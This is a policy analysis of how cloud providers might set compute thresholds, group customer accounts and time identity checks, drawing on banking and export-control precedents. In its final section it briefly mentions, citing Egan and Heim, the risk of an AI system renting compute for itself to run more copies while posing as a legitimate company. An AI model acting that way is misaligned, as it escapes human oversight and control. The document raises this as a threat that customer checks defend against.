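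The boundary could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would identify the largest model so far and, for the next three months, cover any new model at least a tenth as large. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, though the intervals are wide, ranging from 6 to 35 models.

That stability would help anyone who has to plan staffing. However, developers often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true figures it knew. The provider might therefore not know the size of the largest run. One company could also move the boundary for everybody by training a much bigger model. A developer could then fall out of the closely checked group although its own model was no less dangerous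 than before. Kumar and Manning note that whether this matters depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier.

The choice makes a large difference within a few years. This is what would happen to a boundary that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 if the growth rates above continued:

| How the boundary moves | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
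| It follows chip production (2.5 times a year) | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| It follows the largest training run (4.6 times a year) | 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |

Customer tiers can avoid some of this because they have more than one boundary. A provider could keep the lower one fixed, so that customers whose use becomes more worrying as algorithms improve at least have to prove who they are. It could raise the upper one with production to avoid overwhelming its analysts. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest that regulators could lighten the duties on less risky models instead of excluding them altogether.

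When a boundary rises, some customers already under close review will fall below it. To keep track of such companies for almost two more years, BIS proposed in 2024 that companies no longer meeting the thresholds still be required to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

### Counting the customers

Providers could use their billing records to count the customers above any boundary, but the proposed thresholds are not based on such counts. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to affect "only a small number of customers" of a few American providers, but give no figure. The government's information was also incomplete. In January 2024, BIS surveyed companies that it had identified as developing large models. Eight months later, it justified its reporting proposal in the Federal Register partly by saying that it needed to know how many American companies were developing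 such models or had the hardware to do so. It also promised to keep the companies' reports confidential.

Without a direct count, the best starting point is the number of developers. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, running to about the middle of 2025. Twelve companies made them:

| Developer | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
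| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

The three largest developers made 19 of the 33 models. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, so the true number of developers may be higher. Not all of the twelve developers would appear in a cloud provider's customer files, because companies such as Google and Huawei run their own clouds.

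If developers keep producing 2.75 large models each, Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 77 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026 implies 28 developers, and their estimate of 24 models above 10²⁶ implies about nine. Both developer counts are probably too high, because established developers keep adding models, which should raise the average per company.

Customers who run models or do other work on accelerators are harder to count, but a provider that measures total use will have to deal with them too. The estimate below covers all cloud customers worldwide. It starts with a boundary of 800 H100s rented all year, which provide about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

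1. *How much AI compute exists?* Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI data centres used 11 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and expects roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030. Steady growth between those points gives 23 gigawatts in 2026. If servers and cooling double the power each chip needs, that would run about 16 million H100s, or enough of the newer B200s to equal 26 million. The estimate uses 20 million.
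2. *How much do outside customers rent?* Large technology companies use many of their accelerators themselves. The estimate assumes that cloud customers rent 40 percent of the total, or 8 million.
3. *How much of that is above the boundary?* It assumes that customers with at least 800 H100s rent 80 percent of the 8 million, or 6.4 million.
4. *How big are those customers?* The estimate sorts them into three bands, with 800 to 8,000 H100s, 8,000 to 80,000, and 80,000 to 800,000. It assumes typical sizes of 2,500, 25,000 and 250,000.

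The shares in steps 2 and 3 are guesses, but counts of AI models give some guidance on how many customers are in each band. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times as large together receive about ten times as much compute, which implies the same number of models in each band. Epoch AI's database of notable models suggests that lower bands contain more models. By the end of 2023 it contained 4 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and 35 between 10²³ and 10²⁴, or roughly three times as many in each lower band. Cloud customers could be even more concentrated in the lower bands, because the database leaves out obscure models and a start-up can rent accelerators without producing anything notable. The last column below therefore assumes that each band has ten times as many customers as the one above it.

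| Boundary (H100s rented all year) | FLOP a year | Same number in each band | Three times as many in each lower band | Ten times as many in each lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10²⁵ | 70 | 240 | 950 |
| 8,000 | 10²⁶ | 46 | 74 | 94 |
| 80,000 | 10²⁷ | 23 | 18 | 9 |

At 800 H100s, the answer depends overwhelmingly on how customers are spread among the bands. Taking the middle column as the base and changing one assumption at a time gives:

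| Assumption | Range tried | Customers above 800 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute | 16 to 26 million H100s | 190 to 310 |
| Share rented by cloud customers | 20 to 60 percent | 120 to 360 |
| Share of rented compute above the boundary | 60 to 95 percent | 180 to 280 |
| Customers in each lower band | The same number to ten times as many | 70 to 950 |

The estimate ranges from about 20 customers, with all four assumptions at their lowest, to about 2,200, with all four at their highest. Both extremes are unlikely, but no published evidence rules out a figure near 100 or near 1,000.

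The estimate for 8,000 H100s is much firmer. Changing the assumed spread of customer sizes moves it only between 46 and 94 customers, because there is not enough compute for many customers of that size. The share of compute that cloud customers rent matters more at this level, and varying it from 20 to 60 percent gives 37 to 111. These counts are several times the nine or so developers training models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as expected, since large customers also run finished models and experiments. They are still small enough for analysts to get to know each customer. Egan and Heim's "small number" therefore looks right for a boundary of around 10²⁶ FLOP a year, even counting every kind of use.

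The number of customers is even more uncertain below 800 H100s. In the base case, these smaller customers share the remaining 1.6 million rented H100s. If they rented 250 each on average, there would be 6,400 of them, and at 25 each there would be 64,000. A provider choosing where to start verifying identities would need to know which estimate is closer.

These figures cover one year. If every customer's use grew 2.5-fold each year, the number above a fixed boundary of 800 H100s would rise by roughly half annually in the base case. A provider with 240 such customers in 2026 would have more than 500 by 2028 without signing up anyone new. Kumar and Manning forecast similar growth in the number of models above 10²⁵, at 52 percent in 2027.

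The figures also count each reseller as one customer and add up a company's use across all its providers. Providers could replace the weakest assumption in the estimate with fairly little effort by reporting to a regulator how many customers they have in each band, without naming any of them. Before adopting a boundary, the regulator could then see whether enough people are available to do the checks it would require.

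## Adding up accounts, affiliates and time periods

The estimates of how many customers would cross a boundary treated each company as one customer and added up everything it rented, but a provider's billing system keeps a total for each account. One company may open a dozen accounts, rent more capacity through a subsidiary, buy some from a reseller and use two other providers. Monthly billing also splits a three-month training run across at least three bills.

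A rule therefore has to say which accounts make up one customer (the group) and how far back to count (the aggregation window). The count on any given day is then a simple sum:

Customer's total = H100-hours used, added up over every account in the group and every day in the window

Hours on other chips count in proportion to their TPP. In the examples below, the boundary is 2 million H100-hours in 90 days, the equivalent of 926 H100s running continuously.

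### How banks add up cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must treat several smaller transactions as one if they know that the transactions are "by or on behalf of" the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, according to *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so transactions at different branches are added together.

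Whether transactions are made by the same person and whether they are made on behalf of the same person are separate tests. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes a man who deposits $5,000 in cash in his own account and later that day $6,000 in his employer's. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it has to report $11,000, even though part of the money is his employer's.

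Because the test is on whose behalf a transaction is made, banks have to decide how to treat affiliates. FinCEN tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop the presumption if the facts contradict it, for instance if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one regularly pays the other's expenses. In an earlier ruling, FinCEN considered three businesses that all paid their employees from one account. Once a bank concludes that two businesses are not independent, it adds their cash transactions together from then on.

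Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), deposits are added up by business day, and those made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. A $6,000 deposit on Saturday and a $5,000 deposit on Monday therefore total $11,000 for Monday, but a $9,000 deposit on Monday and another on Tuesday are not added together.

A bank can apply these tests because it sees who pays whom. FinCEN expects banks to use information they get in the ordinary course of business, but for a cloud provider that information is little more than names, cards and email addresses. If a cloud rule copied the knowledge standard, most providers would know of few links between companies and have little reason to look for more. The casino standard is somewhat stricter. According to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a copy of the casino regulation, a casino counts as knowing about transactions if any employee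 learns of them at work, including from the casino's own books and logs.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Export law used to treat subsidiaries much as FinCEN does. When BIS put a company on the Entity List, the restrictions covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. If a listed company set up a new subsidiary, BIS had to publish another rule to cover it.

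The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, replaced this with an ownership test. The restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. In the bureau's example, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent, so the rule covers C. It also covers company D, because C owns half of it. A and B indirectly hold only 25 percent of D, but the rule tests each link in the chain separately.

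BIS chose 50 percent because the Treasury already uses that figure for financial sanctions, and exporters should already be screening for it. BIS asked for comments on whether the share should be lower. A significant minority stake or overlapping board membership is a red flag that calls for more investigation. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a business but can't find out how much must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception. Affiliates can ask a government committee to exclude them.

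The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it six weeks later for one year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end of the suspension from November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that an extended trade agreement between the United States and China ends on the same date. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, which will return after that date unless the agency acts. The separate remote access rule is in force and depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

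A provider would need to adapt the affiliates rule to count compute, because the rule passes on restrictions, not quantities. Suppose X and Y each own half of a joint venture. Each rents 600 H100s, and the venture rents 400. A restriction on either owner would also apply to the venture, but a provider counting compute has to decide whose total should include the venture's 400 chips. It could add them to both, giving X and Y 1,000 each, since either might use them. This counts 400 chips twice, which would matter for industry statistics but not for deciding who gets a closer check. The provider shouldn't combine all three into one customer with 1,600, because X and Y may otherwise be competitors.

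### Who counts as one customer

A provider might group accounts using any of at least six tests. Two cases show how much the results can differ. In the first, a university has 40 laboratories, each with its own account and 25 H100s. In the second, an investment fund owns 60 percent of one company, 55 percent of another, 30 percent of a third and 10 percent of a fourth, and each company rents 350 H100s.

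| Test | Accounts it joins | University's largest total | Fund's largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same legal person | All accounts of one registered organisation | 1,000 | 350 |
| Majority ownership | Companies with an owner holding 50 percent or more | 1,000 | 700 |
| Lower share | The same, with 25 percent or more | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Actual control | Accounts that the same people direct | 25 if the laboratories run themselves | 350 if the companies run themselves |
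| Common ultimate parent | All companies under one top company | 1,000 | 700 if the fund counts as a parent |
| Shared identifiers | Accounts with the same card, phone number or internet address | 1,000 or more | 350, unless the companies share a card |

The university crosses the boundary of 926 H100s under five of the six tests, though no laboratory is doing anything large. Checking the university's identity and ownership once would be enough for all 40 laboratories and would take little effort. Asking all 40 what they use their chips for would take far more effort and probably reveal nothing of interest. A provider could count the whole university when deciding whether to verify it. When deciding whether to investigate further, the provider could count only the largest laboratory or linked cluster, which it can identify from its allocation logs.

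The fund's companies cross the boundary only under the 25 percent test. They may be unrelated businesses, or even rivals, that share only an investor. The 25 percent test can also put one company in several groups, because up to four owners can each hold 25 percent of it. Neither ownership test would link a company to a founder who owns a tenth of it but controls it through special voting shares. Actual control describes the risk better than ownership does, because the risk depends on who could direct all the chips to one purpose. But the provider has to judge control from board seats, contracts and management, and the customer can dispute the result.

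Shared identifiers are easy to check but unreliable. Everyone on a campus network may appear to have the same internet address, so the test could merge students' personal accounts with the university's. Two subsidiaries of the same company that pay with different cards would stay separate. BIS faced a similar problem with physical addresses. It lists some that it associates with diversion, but it did not extend the affiliates rule to subsidiaries of unnamed companies operating there, partly because such an address may belong to a firm that provides office services to many others.

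Majority ownership is probably the best default for combining affiliates' compute, with a way for companies to show that they run separately. This reverses FinCEN's presumption, which suits banks because they can see money moving between businesses. A cloud provider can't, so the company has to supply the evidence. A stake of 25 to 50 percent, or a shared identifier, would prompt a question from the provider but wouldn't join the accounts automatically. The provider would do better to write to the parent, because telling one portfolio company that the group has crossed the boundary reveals something about how much compute the others use.

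### Customers behind a reseller

Ownership tests fail when a customer buys through resellers. A start-up could rent 500 H100s from each of two resellers of the same provider. Neither reseller owns the start-up, so no ownership test would count the two rentals together.

The cash rule's "on behalf of" test does make the connection. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) considered a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, so it had to report them as one.

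A cloud reseller is usually an independent business, not the provider's agent, and the provider may have no right to its client list. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar chain for chips sold as hardware, where a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. They judge that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible. Rented compute is easier to track in one respect, because the provider still has the chips and can make reporting a condition of continued supply.

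The provider could count all of a reseller's hours toward the reseller until it names the companies that used them. A reseller with 1,500 H100s and no named clients would count as a very large customer. If it named its clients, their hours would move to their own totals, and the start-up's two halves would add up to 1,000. Resellers would object that their client lists are valuable and that the provider could use them to approach clients directly. An auditor could instead hold the names and give the provider only matching codes and hours.

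### Over what period

The window matters as much as the group. Four kinds are possible:

- A *calendar window* restarts on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter.
- A *rolling window* always covers the most recent days, such as the last 90.
- A *per-project window* covers everything a customer spends on one piece of work, however long it takes.
- A *lifetime window* never restarts.

The table below gives the highest total that each of four customers would reach under each window, in millions of H100-hours. With the boundary at 2 million, every customer crosses it under at least one window, but none crosses it under all four windows.

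| Customer | Calendar quarter | Rolling 90 days | Per project | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 H100s for one training run, 2 March to 30 April | 1.08 | 2.16 (over) | 2.16 (over) | 2.16 (over) |
| 800 H100s for one training run of 150 days | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.88 (over) | 2.88 (over) |
| 1,200 H100s for a year, divided equally among ten projects | 2.65 (over) | 2.59 (over) | 1.05 | 10.5 (over) |
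| 100 H100s for three years, divided equally among ten projects | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 2.63 (over) |

The calendar window misses the first customer only because its run spans the end of March, with 1.08 million hours on each side of that date. Under a calendar window, a customer can use almost twice the boundary in a short period if the dates fall conveniently. A rolling window removes this dependence on dates. It requires the provider to keep 90 daily totals for each customer, which is very little data.

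The second customer's run is too slow for a 90-day window. The provider could add a second rolling window of a year, but a yearly threshold of 2.8 million hours, just low enough to catch this customer, would also catch anyone who kept 320 H100s running all year. Counting by project would avoid that and match laws that set a FLOP threshold for a single model. But the customer decides what to call a project. A company could describe the first stage of training and the later fine-tuning as separate work, and the provider would have no independent way to check.

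Lifetime totals have the opposite problem, because every customer that stays long enough will eventually cross the boundary, including one that never rents more than 100 chips. A hospital with a small, steady need would end up in the same tier as a company that trained a large model in two months. A lifetime total is useful for deciding when to refresh a long-standing customer's records, but it is a poor measure of what the customer could do now.

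Rolling totals also fall when use stops. The first customer passes 2 million hours on 26 April. Its earliest days of use begin to leave the window on 31 May, and its total drops below the boundary on 4 June. A six-week review would finish after the customer had returned to the lower tier. The rule should therefore keep a customer in the higher tier for a fixed time after it crosses, perhaps a year, whatever its later total.

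### A daily count

A provider could run the following procedure every night:

1. Take each account's accelerator-hours for the day and convert them to H100-hours using each chip's TPP. The provider has this data.
2. Add up the accounts of each registered organisation. The provider needs a company registration number, which most signup forms don't ask for.
3. Move resold hours from the reseller to the final users it has named, and leave the rest with the reseller. The provider depends on the reseller for this.
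4. Add each company's hours to the total of every owner with 50 percent or more, following the chain upwards. Skip companies that have shown they run separately. The provider needs ownership records, which it mostly lacks.
5. Add the last 90 days for each group and compare the total with the boundary.
6. Record any group that has crossed, pass it to a reviewer, and warn groups above 80 percent.
7. Send a reviewer a list of accounts that share a card, phone number or address but belong to different groups.

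Suppose a company rents 400 H100s on one account and 150 of Nvidia's newer B200s on another. The B200s count as 341 H100s, so the company's own total is 741 H100s, or 1.6 million H100-hours over 90 days. A subsidiary in which it owns 60 percent rents 200 H100s, and a reseller reports that the company rents another 100 through it. The group's total is then 1,041 H100s, or 2.25 million H100-hours. Without steps 3 and 4, the provider would count only 1.6 million H100-hours, four-fifths of the boundary.

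Step 4 creates a circular problem for the three-tier scheme described earlier. The provider asks about owners only when a customer enters Tier 2, but it cannot tell whether a customer belongs in Tier 2 without knowing the owners. Ten subsidiaries could each stay in Tier 1 while their group's combined use was far above the boundary. The simplest solution is to ask every company at signup whether another organisation owns half or more of it and, if so, which one. The provider would check the answers only when a group's total approached a boundary. This would add one line to the signup form, and a subsidiary that wanted to hide its owner would have to make a false statement on record.

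Checking the statements is harder than collecting them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised platforms that search corporate filings and similar public records for hidden links. They rate the effectiveness of such checks as medium and consider them suitable for screening before a sale but not for continuous monitoring. A provider that counts usage daily has accurate hours for the previous day, but its ownership information may be a year old. It could recheck the largest groups every few months and ask customers to report changes of ownership.

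### Adding up use across rival providers

Even a perfect daily count covers only one provider. No provider can correct this alone, because its rivals have the missing records and good reasons not to share them. The cash rule has the same limit, since it adds up deposits at two branches of one bank but not at two banks.

Asking customers to declare their own totals would rely on their honesty. The alternative is a shared reporting platform that receives figures from every provider and adds them up. The twice-yearly reports to BIS or an auditor that Avellar and Grunewald propose would already provide part of this. If every report identified each customer by its company registration number, BIS could add up the figures. Twice-yearly reports would be too infrequent to catch a two-month training run while it is happening, but they would identify the customer afterwards.

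The platform would need data on only some customers. If a customer's total across five providers exceeds 2 million hours, at least one provider must supply more than 400,000, or about 185 H100s running continuously. Providers could report only customers above that level, and the platform would then ask the other providers about those customers alone. The reporting level falls as the number of providers grows. With 20 providers, it would be 100,000 hours, or 46 H100s, and the platform would hold records on many ordinary businesses.

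A provider told only that a customer is "above the boundary" can still learn about the customer's purchases elsewhere. If the provider supplies 600,000 hours and the boundary is 2 million, the customer must buy more than 1.4 million hours from other providers, which would be very useful to the provider's sales staff. A competitor could also infer from a sudden rise in a start-up's hours that it has begun training a new model. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection, because company registration numbers are public and anyone who knows how the codes work could generate one for every company on the register.

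The risk is greater because providers and their customers often compete in AI as well. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either run very large clouds or have close partnerships with companies that do, and that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these relationships. They expect compute oversight in general to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This reasoning applies less well to a shared platform, which has to collect data on customers that look fairly small at each provider.

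A government agency or an independent body would therefore be a better operator than the providers. It could keep the totals, contact the customer directly, and tell a provider only that it must check the customer more closely. The provider would still learn that the customer used a lot of compute elsewhere, but not how much. The operator would hold a sensitive record of who is building what, so it would need strict limits on access and on how long it kept the data.

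Whether the platform is worthwhile depends on what the tiers are for. It would add little for large training runs, which developers usually keep in one cluster. But without a shared count, a scheme meant to find customers running thousands of copies of a model would miss many of them, which is the strongest reason to accept the platform's drawbacks. The platform would still miss compute from providers in countries that don't take part. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

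## Checking before a training run or after the compute is used

A provider that counts compute daily learns that a customer has crossed a boundary only after the customer has used the compute. If the customer was training a model, the run may be nearly finished by then. To step in earlier, the provider has to rely on the customer's order or a forecast instead of a measured total.

### Four moments for a check

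A provider can check a customer when the customer signs up, reserves capacity, or asks for a higher quota (the cap on how many accelerators it can run at once). It can also check when the customer's metered use crosses the boundary, or in a later review.

| Moment | What the provider knows | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Signup | Name, contact details and means of payment | Any use at all |
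| Reservation or higher quota | Also the type and number of chips and, for a reservation, how long the customer wants them | Any use of the new capacity |
| Metered use crosses the boundary | Also the hours used so far and the broad pattern of use | Only further use |
| Later review | The full record for the period | Only future business |

At signup, a student and a company that will train a large model next year fill in the same form, so the provider can only use checks it can afford to run on everyone.

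A reservation is much more informative. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could treat it as a sign of high risk when a customer requests far more compute than developers typically use on leading models. A provider that only measured usage might not notice the same customer until months later.

Once the customer is using the chips, the provider can compare what the customer is doing with what the customer said it would do. Egan and Heim give the example of use that looks like training when the provider would have expected the customer to be running a finished model. The provider can stop the rest of the work, but it can't undo the part already done.

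A review after the customer has used the compute, such as the twice-yearly audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, gives the provider the most information about that use. The provider can refuse further business and tell the authorities who used the chips, which may help them trace a model that has caused harm. But by then the customer may have moved the model to its own machines.

### Knowing the total in advance

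Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can't easily tell beforehand which customers will pass any threshold based on total FLOP, because the total builds up as the customer works. The customer may not know either, because developers refine a model repeatedly. Egan and Heim note that the whole process may take two to four times as much compute as the training itself.

Egan and Heim argue that providers can check large users before a training run because those users have to request compute in advance. Accelerators were scarce in 2023 and developers preferred to have them in one connected cluster, so a developer who needed thousands had to ask for them ahead of time. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through sales staff, who might already check that the customer could pay. For customers who can't say how much they will need, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80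 percent of the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

The weakest part of this answer in 2026 is its assumption that chips are scarce. Epoch AI's figures show chip sales growing quickly since 2024, but demand has grown too, so sales figures alone don't show how easily a customer can get a thousand accelerators at short notice. In any case, a scheme that depends on a shortage would stop working when the shortage ended, because providers with idle chips have a strong incentive to rent them out on demand.

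The preference for one large cluster is more durable, though it may be weakening. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes international controls that would let governments halt the largest training runs. It cites research from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showing that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips, at comparable performance. A developer using such methods could split a large run across several smaller rentals, none of which would stand out to a salesperson.

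Whether sales staff get involved also depends on where the boundary is. At $5 an hour, 2 million H100-hours cost $10 million, which few customers would spend without talking to anyone. If the boundary were 100,000 hours, a customer could reach it by spending $500,000 to run about 46 H100s for 90 days. Companies that run finished models are harder to predict at any size, because their compute use grows with their audience.

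Egan and Heim's answer therefore still works for reserved clusters, because customers request them in advance whether or not chips are scarce. It is much less reliable for on-demand capacity.

### Two customers with the same total

Suppose the boundary is again 2 million H100-hours in 90 days. One customer signs a contract in June for 1,000 H100s for 90 days from 1 July. A second customer rents on demand from the same date, running 200 H100s for 45 days while it tests ideas, then 1,800 for another 45 days. Both use 2.16 million H100-hours.

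| | Reserved | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's forecast of the 90-day total on day 45 | 2.16 million hours | 0.43 million hours, if use continues as before |
| Reaches 50 percent of the boundary | Day 42 | Day 64 |
| Reaches 80 percent | Day 67 | Day 78 |
| Crosses the boundary | Day 84 | Day 87 |
| Time between the 80 percent warning and crossing | 17 days | 9 days |

The provider knows in June that the reserving customer will cross the boundary in September, so it can finish a thorough investigation before the customer uses any chips. For the on-demand customer, the forecast is wrong by a factor of five until day 46, when use jumps ninefold. Even then, the provider can't tell whether the jump will last six weeks or a weekend. Two days at 1,800 H100s would reach only 4 percent of the boundary.

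The provider can't forecast the on-demand total, but it can calculate the earliest date on which the customer could cross the threshold. At 1,800 H100s, that date is 41 days after the jump. Quotas make the calculation more useful because a customer capped at 925 H100s can't reach 2 million hours in 90 days, even if it runs them continuously. A provider that sets this cap will therefore always receive a request for a higher quota before anyone crosses the threshold. It will also receive requests from customers who want many chips for a weekend, and it needs a quick way to handle them.

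Warnings based on metered use help least with the largest customers. A company running 60,000 H100s would pass 2 million H100-hours in about 33 hours, and the 80 percent warning would come less than 7 hours before that. The provider has to check such a company when the company orders the cluster.

Timing the check is simpler if the threshold is an amount of capacity, as in the remote access rule. An operator decides when to give a customer its 758th H100, so it can check first. The chip supplier has less control, because the data centre can change how it uses the chips after delivery. The National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would identify such changes, instead of limiting checks to the original sale. A cloud provider can notice changes more easily because it can look at its own records every day.

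### How banks time their checks

Under US rules, a bank must verify and record the name and address of the person presenting a cash transaction of more than $10,000 before concluding it, according to the eCFR's *Identification required*. The eCFR's *Filing of reports* then gives the bank until 15 days after the day of the transaction to report it to the government. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal also used a 15-day limit for reports on training runs.

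A bank can check a customer's identity before accepting money because it already knows the amount, just as a cloud provider knows the size of a reservation. On-demand use is more like payment by instalments, which US law treats differently. When a business receives several related cash payments, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a report within 15 days of the payment that takes the 12-month total above $10,000. A car dealer who receives $4,000 in January, April and July for the same car has to report within 15 days of the July payment, and is not expected to predict the total in January.

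Cloud providers could copy this division by verifying identity beforehand and reporting later. However, they can't delay as long in investigating what a customer is doing. Authorities can sometimes recover money weeks after a transaction, but a customer who has downloaded a trained model can keep copies anywhere.

### What early and late checks cost

An early check can hold up a customer who has done nothing wrong. At $5 an hour each, 1,000 H100s cost $120,000 a day. If a review runs two weeks past the start of a reservation, the customer or the provider loses about $1.7 million of chip time. The provider can avoid most of this loss by starting the review when the customer signs, but an on-demand customer has no waiting period between signing up and using the chips.

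Before a run, the provider also has to guess the customer's intent from only the customer's description of its plans, which may be vague for honest reasons. A start-up that asks for 1,000 accelerators may not have decided whether to train its own model or adapt someone else's. The provider can record the description and look again if the customer buys more compute than the stated project should need. Egan and Heim include such purchases among the changes to watch for.

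A provider that checks customers before a training run will investigate some who never use the compute they request. If 50 customers a year ask for enough capacity to cross the boundary and only 20 cross it, 60 percent of the reviews will have covered customers who stayed below it. Those reviews still have some value, because a customer with a large quota could have used it at any time, but the analysts could have spent longer on the other 20.

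Late checks avoid these false alarms but have a much worse drawback. When the on-demand customer above crosses the boundary on day 87, it has used 93 percent of its compute. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, known as checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. If the provider cuts this customer off, the customer can take its latest checkpoint to another provider and finish the run with about 160,000 more hours. The second provider will count only those hours, which are 8 percent of the boundary.

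Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls that block a training run in advance to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying wages, and penalties after a violation to collecting back taxes. Late checks are weaker for compute because fining a developer does not remove the model, whereas collecting back taxes repairs most of the damage.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe *model locking*, a technology that would make late checks more effective. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model outside an approved environment until an oversight body released the key. This would let a regulator investigate after training but before the model is released. They estimate that the method needs one to five years of research and note that it would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

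If a provider counts all of a customer's compute, instead of only its training runs, a metered check can come before the final training run begins. For example, if the final run takes 2 million hours and the whole project takes two to four times as much, a developer that does its experiments first will have used 2 to 6 million hours before the final run, which is enough to reach the boundary. This works only if the developer ran the experiments with the same provider and within the aggregation window.

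### Provisional access and hard stops

A provider can reduce both problems by letting a customer start work under a limit and raising the limit as the checks progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version of this for individual chips. Each chip would be licensed for a set number of operations, after which it would slow down severely or shut off until an outside authority renewed the licence. Manufacturers could introduce this by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, although well-resourced users might tamper with the firmware or forge licences.

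A cloud provider already controls access to the chips, so it doesn't need special firmware. It could give every on-demand customer an initial budget of 1 million H100-hours, half the boundary, and release the rest once the customer had sent its company and ownership documents. The on-demand customer in the example would run out on day 64 if it ignored the request for documents. If it replied promptly, it could keep working while the provider's analysts had another 23 days to investigate before the customer crossed the boundary.

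Some reviews will be unfinished when the customer reaches the boundary, so the provider may want to allow a grace period. A period measured in days, like the remote access rule's 90-day transition, is generous to the largest users. A customer with 1,800 H100s could use another 1.3 million GPU-hours in 30 days. An allowance measured in compute is more even across customers. An extra 200,000 GPU-hours would last that customer between four and five days, and a company with 60,000 H100s a little over three hours.

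Al Ramiah and colleagues propose requiring providers to deny compute above the threshold to customers who remain unverified. Under their proposal, penalties for providers that failed to comply could rise from fines to bans on access or criminal prosecution. As a precedent for serious enforcement, they cite the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

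A hard stop is most reasonable when the customer has not supplied its documents. If the customer has answered everything and the provider is still reviewing the answers, a stop punishes the customer for the provider's delay. But the provider earns money while the customer keeps working, so an open-ended extension would give it a reason to review slowly. The fixed grace allowance limits how much the provider can gain from delay.

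The consequences of cutting off a customer also depend on what the customer is doing. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so an interruption mostly means lost time and money. If the customer is running a service for a hospital or a million app users, cutting it off also harms people who had no part in the dispute. The provider could instead freeze such a customer at its current number of chips until the review ends. The customer's total compute use would keep rising, so the freeze would need an end date too.

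A customer can also cross the boundary without warning. Suppose a reseller names its clients at the end of each month, and the provider discovers that one of them is also a direct customer. The company's total might jump overnight from 60 to 120 percent of the boundary. Stopping its work at once would be unfair if the company had never hidden the connection, so the provider could start the grace allowance on the day it learned of the link. If the link is between a subsidiary and an owner it failed to name at signup, the provider has a much better reason to stop the work immediately.

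## What enhanced due diligence would ask of a customer

When a customer enters the top tier, the provider has to ask for more than the registration papers and owners' names that Tier 2 requires. Two proposals list what it might ask for. Avellar and Grunewald wrote theirs for companies that export chips to high-risk customers, and most of it suits cloud providers too. Egan and Heim adapted theirs from banking. Together, the lists cover a customer's legal identity, owners, directors, funding, intended use, locations, end users and security.

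### Who the customer is

A company would first have to prove that it exists. Egan and Heim would ask for its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number and articles of association, which set out how the company governs itself. The provider compares these with the government register in the company's home country, and can catch a forged certificate by looking up the entry itself. But registering a real company with no business behind it is cheap in many countries, and anyone can copy a real company's number, so the provider should also confirm that the person placing the order works there. Knowing the customer's legal identity gives the police someone to pursue if something goes wrong. Egan and Heim also mention the risk that an AI system tries to rent compute for itself, perhaps to run more copies, in which case it would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

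To trace the owners, the provider can use the familiar test of substantial control or a 25 percent stake, as the Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 did. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider collect the full structure of parents and subsidiaries, with ownership percentages. Egan and Heim would also have it collect each beneficial owner's aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, to help tell apart people with the same name.

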